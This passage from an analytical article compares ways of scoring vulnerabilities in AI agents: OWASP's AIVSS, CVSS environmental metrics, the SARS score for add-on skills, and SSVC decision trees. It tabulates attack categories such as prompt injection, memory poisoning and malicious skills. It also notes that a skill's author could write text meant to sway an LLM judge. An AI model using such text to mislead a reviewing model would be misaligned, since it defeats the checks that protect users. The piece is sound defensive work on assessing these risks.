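Most of the ten factors describe one installation of an agent. The library in the example has no autonomy or memory, and its maker couldn't have filled in the table above. OWASP accepts this and tells companies to reassess an agent whenever they significantly change its tools, models, memory or connections. An AIVSS score in a CVE record would therefore be right only for agents set up like the one the assessor had in mind.

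When most of an AIVSS score comes from the agent's abilities, OWASP advises owners to restrict the agent and says that patching alone "will not materially reduce AIVSS risk". That is reasonable for a prompt injection flaw whose patch blocks only one of many routes, but wrong for a flaw that a patch removes completely, because the agent's abilities then have nothing to amplify.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), which seems to be the only validation study, also scored deployments. It examined Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. The study listed 48 threats across five architectures and used AIVSS to score each threat separately for every architecture it applied to. Eight of the 48 reached the High band in at least one architecture. Such a low share would be hard to get for highly autonomous agents at version 0.8's default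 settings, so the study must have used milder values than those in OWASP's examples, unless it used an earlier version.

Aviv and colleagues also ran a study with eight raters to test whether independent experts would assign the same severity bands. The study measures consistency on one protocol, so it can't show whether threats with high scores do more damage.

A study of another framework suggests that assessors will differ mostly over controls that are documented but not observably enforced. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They chose the same level in 60% of 30 cases and came within one level in 96.7%. Most of their disagreements concerned controls of this kind.

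AIVSS assessors have to make nearly the same judgement when they decide whether protection is partial or strong. A half-point disagreement on one of the ten factors would change the example agent's score by only about 0.2 points. A one-level disagreement on mitigation would change the score by about 1.4 points and could move it from High to Medium.

OWASP also surveyed its own contributors in December 2025 about which of ten agent risks were worst. It calls the result an "external validation signal", but the validation is weak because people who helped design a system are likely to share its assumptions. The answers also don't match the worked examples very well. Contributors ranked manipulation of an agent's goals among the top three risks, while the example for that risk has the lowest score of the ten. The two results are compatible because each example is only one scenario, but the mismatch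 shows that a score for one scenario is a poor guide to a whole category.

### Scoring add-on skills with a language model

Agents such as OpenClaw can load add-on skills written by strangers. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *SkillVetBench*, had language models read skills and score them in two ways. One is an ordinary CVSS 4.0 vector. The other is their own Skill Agentic Risk Score (SARS), which rates five properties from 0 to 3:

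- instruction risk: how easily outside text can change what the skill does
- data: how sensitive the data it handles is
- irreversibility: whether anyone can undo its actions
- blast radius: how many people or systems the harm could reach
- chaining: how much more dangerous it becomes in combination with other skills

The SARS formula gives instruction risk, blast radius and chaining a weight of 2, and data sensitivity and irreversibility a weight of 1.5, then divides the total by 2.7 to get a score out of 10. For example, a skill that searches a mailbox and deletes messages gets 3 for instruction risk, 2 for data sensitivity, 3 for irreversibility, 1 for blast radius and 2 for chaining. Its weighted total is 19.5, which gives a score of 7.2. Unlike AIVSS, SARS considers whether an action can be undone and how sensitive the data is, both of which matter a great deal when an agent goes wrong.

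The next table gives the average values for a set of 100 skills, 78 of them known to be malicious. The values in the SARS column are calculated by applying the formula to these averages.

| Category | Instruction risk | Data | Irreversibility | Blast radius | Chaining | SARS | CVSS 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | 2.11 | 1.56 | 2.11 | 2.00 | 2.11 | 6.6 | 4.54 |
| Command injection | 2.19 | 1.70 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 2.19 | 6.3 | 4.16 |
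| Privilege abuse | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 6.2 | 4.08 |
| Prompt injection | 2.00 | 1.32 | 1.79 | 1.32 | 2.00 | 5.7 | 3.57 |
| Unsafe file operations | 2.00 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 5.2 | 2.62 |
| Supply chain | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 5.1 | 2.30 |
| Data exposure | 2.00 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 5.1 | 1.84 |
| No issue | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.7 | 0.00 |

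Average SARS and CVSS scores put the skill categories in the same order, apart from a near tie at the bottom. The SARS averages are higher throughout but add almost nothing to the ranking, though individual skills may differ more than these averages do. Hossain and colleagues conclude that SARS reveals dangers that CVSS misses. They emphasise the supply chain and data exposure skills, which have low CVSS scores although the model flagged them as suspicious.

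The CVSS scores are also a poor substitute for a trained analyst's. The researchers' prompt set the attack vector to Network and the attack complexity to Low for every skill, so those two metrics could not distinguish one skill from another. CVSS is also meant to rate mistakes in a product, whereas a malicious skill does what its author intended.

One skill in the study, windows-control, operates a Windows desktop. The model gave it a CVSS score of 10.0 and a SARS score of 8.0, and classified it as malicious. The marketplace rated it only suspicious in its own review. The model's CVSS vector listed the skill as already under attack, but the model had read only the skill's files, which could not have confirmed an attack. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a desktop automation tool needs many of the same powers as malware.

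Results depended heavily on the judging model, with the share of labelled skills in which it found problems ranging from 35% for Mixtral-8x7B to 95% for Qwen2.5-32B. The study reports that its system caught all 78 malicious skills and wrongly flagged none of the 22 harmless ones, but it also lists a precision of 0.96, which would mean about three false alarms. These models are old, and newer ones would probably do better. But even a stronger model wouldn't have access to instructions that a skill downloads later, and a skill's author could still write text meant to sway the judge. Both problems are among the limits that the researchers list.

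### Filling in CVSS instead

A company could also keep CVSS and fill in the threat and environmental metrics, which most people leave blank. FIRST, whose CVSS SIG maintains the system, doesn't seem to have published guidance on scoring flaws in AI systems. The SIG's general guide, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, strongly recommends that organisations add these metrics to the base score and offers a way to introduce them in stages.

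For the library's flaw, the assistant's owner would leave the score at 5.3. The agent's owner would raise it to 8.7, or to 9.4 if the agent could also do full harm to other systems. This separates the two programs more clearly than AIVSS did, by at least 3.4 points instead of 2.5. The vector also shows why the score rose. The main output of AIVSS is a single number, and OWASP lets assessors omit the values behind it except in machine-readable reports, where the format requires them.

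Precise restrictions can also lower the score through the environmental metrics. If the owner moves the agent into a sandbox with no secrets in it, they can lower the rating for harm to the vulnerable system, and others can check the reason for the change. In AIVSS, the owner would have to decide whether the sandbox counts as partial or strong protection.

Some gaps in CVSS remain even when more metrics are filled in. AIVSS has a factor for persistence, which no CVSS score reflects. But AIVSS is no better than CVSS at showing how often an injection works, because its factor for non-determinism doesn't record that.

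### Using a decision tree

Decision trees such as SSVC don't calculate a score, so a Low answer to one question can't cancel a High answer to another. OWASP is also helping to draft an SSVC tree for agents and intends people to use it alongside AIVSS. A tree for agents could ask whether text from strangers reaches the model, whether the agent can act before a person checks, and whether anyone can undo the result. The owners of the assistant and the agent would answer the last two questions differently, and neither would need to decide how many points an answer is worth.

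Decision trees such as SSVC still require judgement. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared how several systems, including SSVC, sorted the same CVEs into levels, and found agreement close to what chance would produce. SSVC's own results agreed only weakly with each other when the answer about an organisation's mission and the public's well-being changed. Some of this variation is intended, because a hospital and a game studio should reach different decisions about the same flaw. But one careless answer can also change the action, and a company switching from scores to a tree should expect its patching order to change considerably. The comparison can't show which order would prevent more attacks.

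### Who has the information?

The proposals differ in their formulas, but the harder problem is who can supply the inputs.

| Method | Who must supply the information | When they know it |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS base score | The software's maker or a CNA | When they publish the flaw |
| CVSS threat metric | Someone who watches for attacks | After publication, and it can change at any time |
| CVSS environmental metrics | Each owner | After installation, and again after changes to the set-up |
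| AIVSS | A CNA or assessor for the CVSS score, and the agent's developers and owner for the factors and mitigations | Once the agent has its tools and permissions, and again after each significant change |
| SARS | A language model that reads the skill | Before anyone installs the skill |
| SSVC | CISA for three answers, and each organisation for two | Partly at publication, partly after installation |

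AIVSS and the CVSS environmental metrics need almost the same facts from the same people. An owner who knows enough to fill in the ten AIVSS factors accurately can also say what an attacker could read, change or stop through the agent, and CVSS turns that into a score that existing software can use. Both systems will give an unreliable score if the owner doesn't know which tools the agent has.

Makers of complete agents know at release whether their product asks for approval, keeps a memory or runs commands by default. They could publish those defaults next to the CVSS vector, using OWASP's ten factors as a checklist, and each owner would then need to correct only what they had changed. The maker of a library couldn't do this, so the owner of an agent built on it would have to assess all ten factors.
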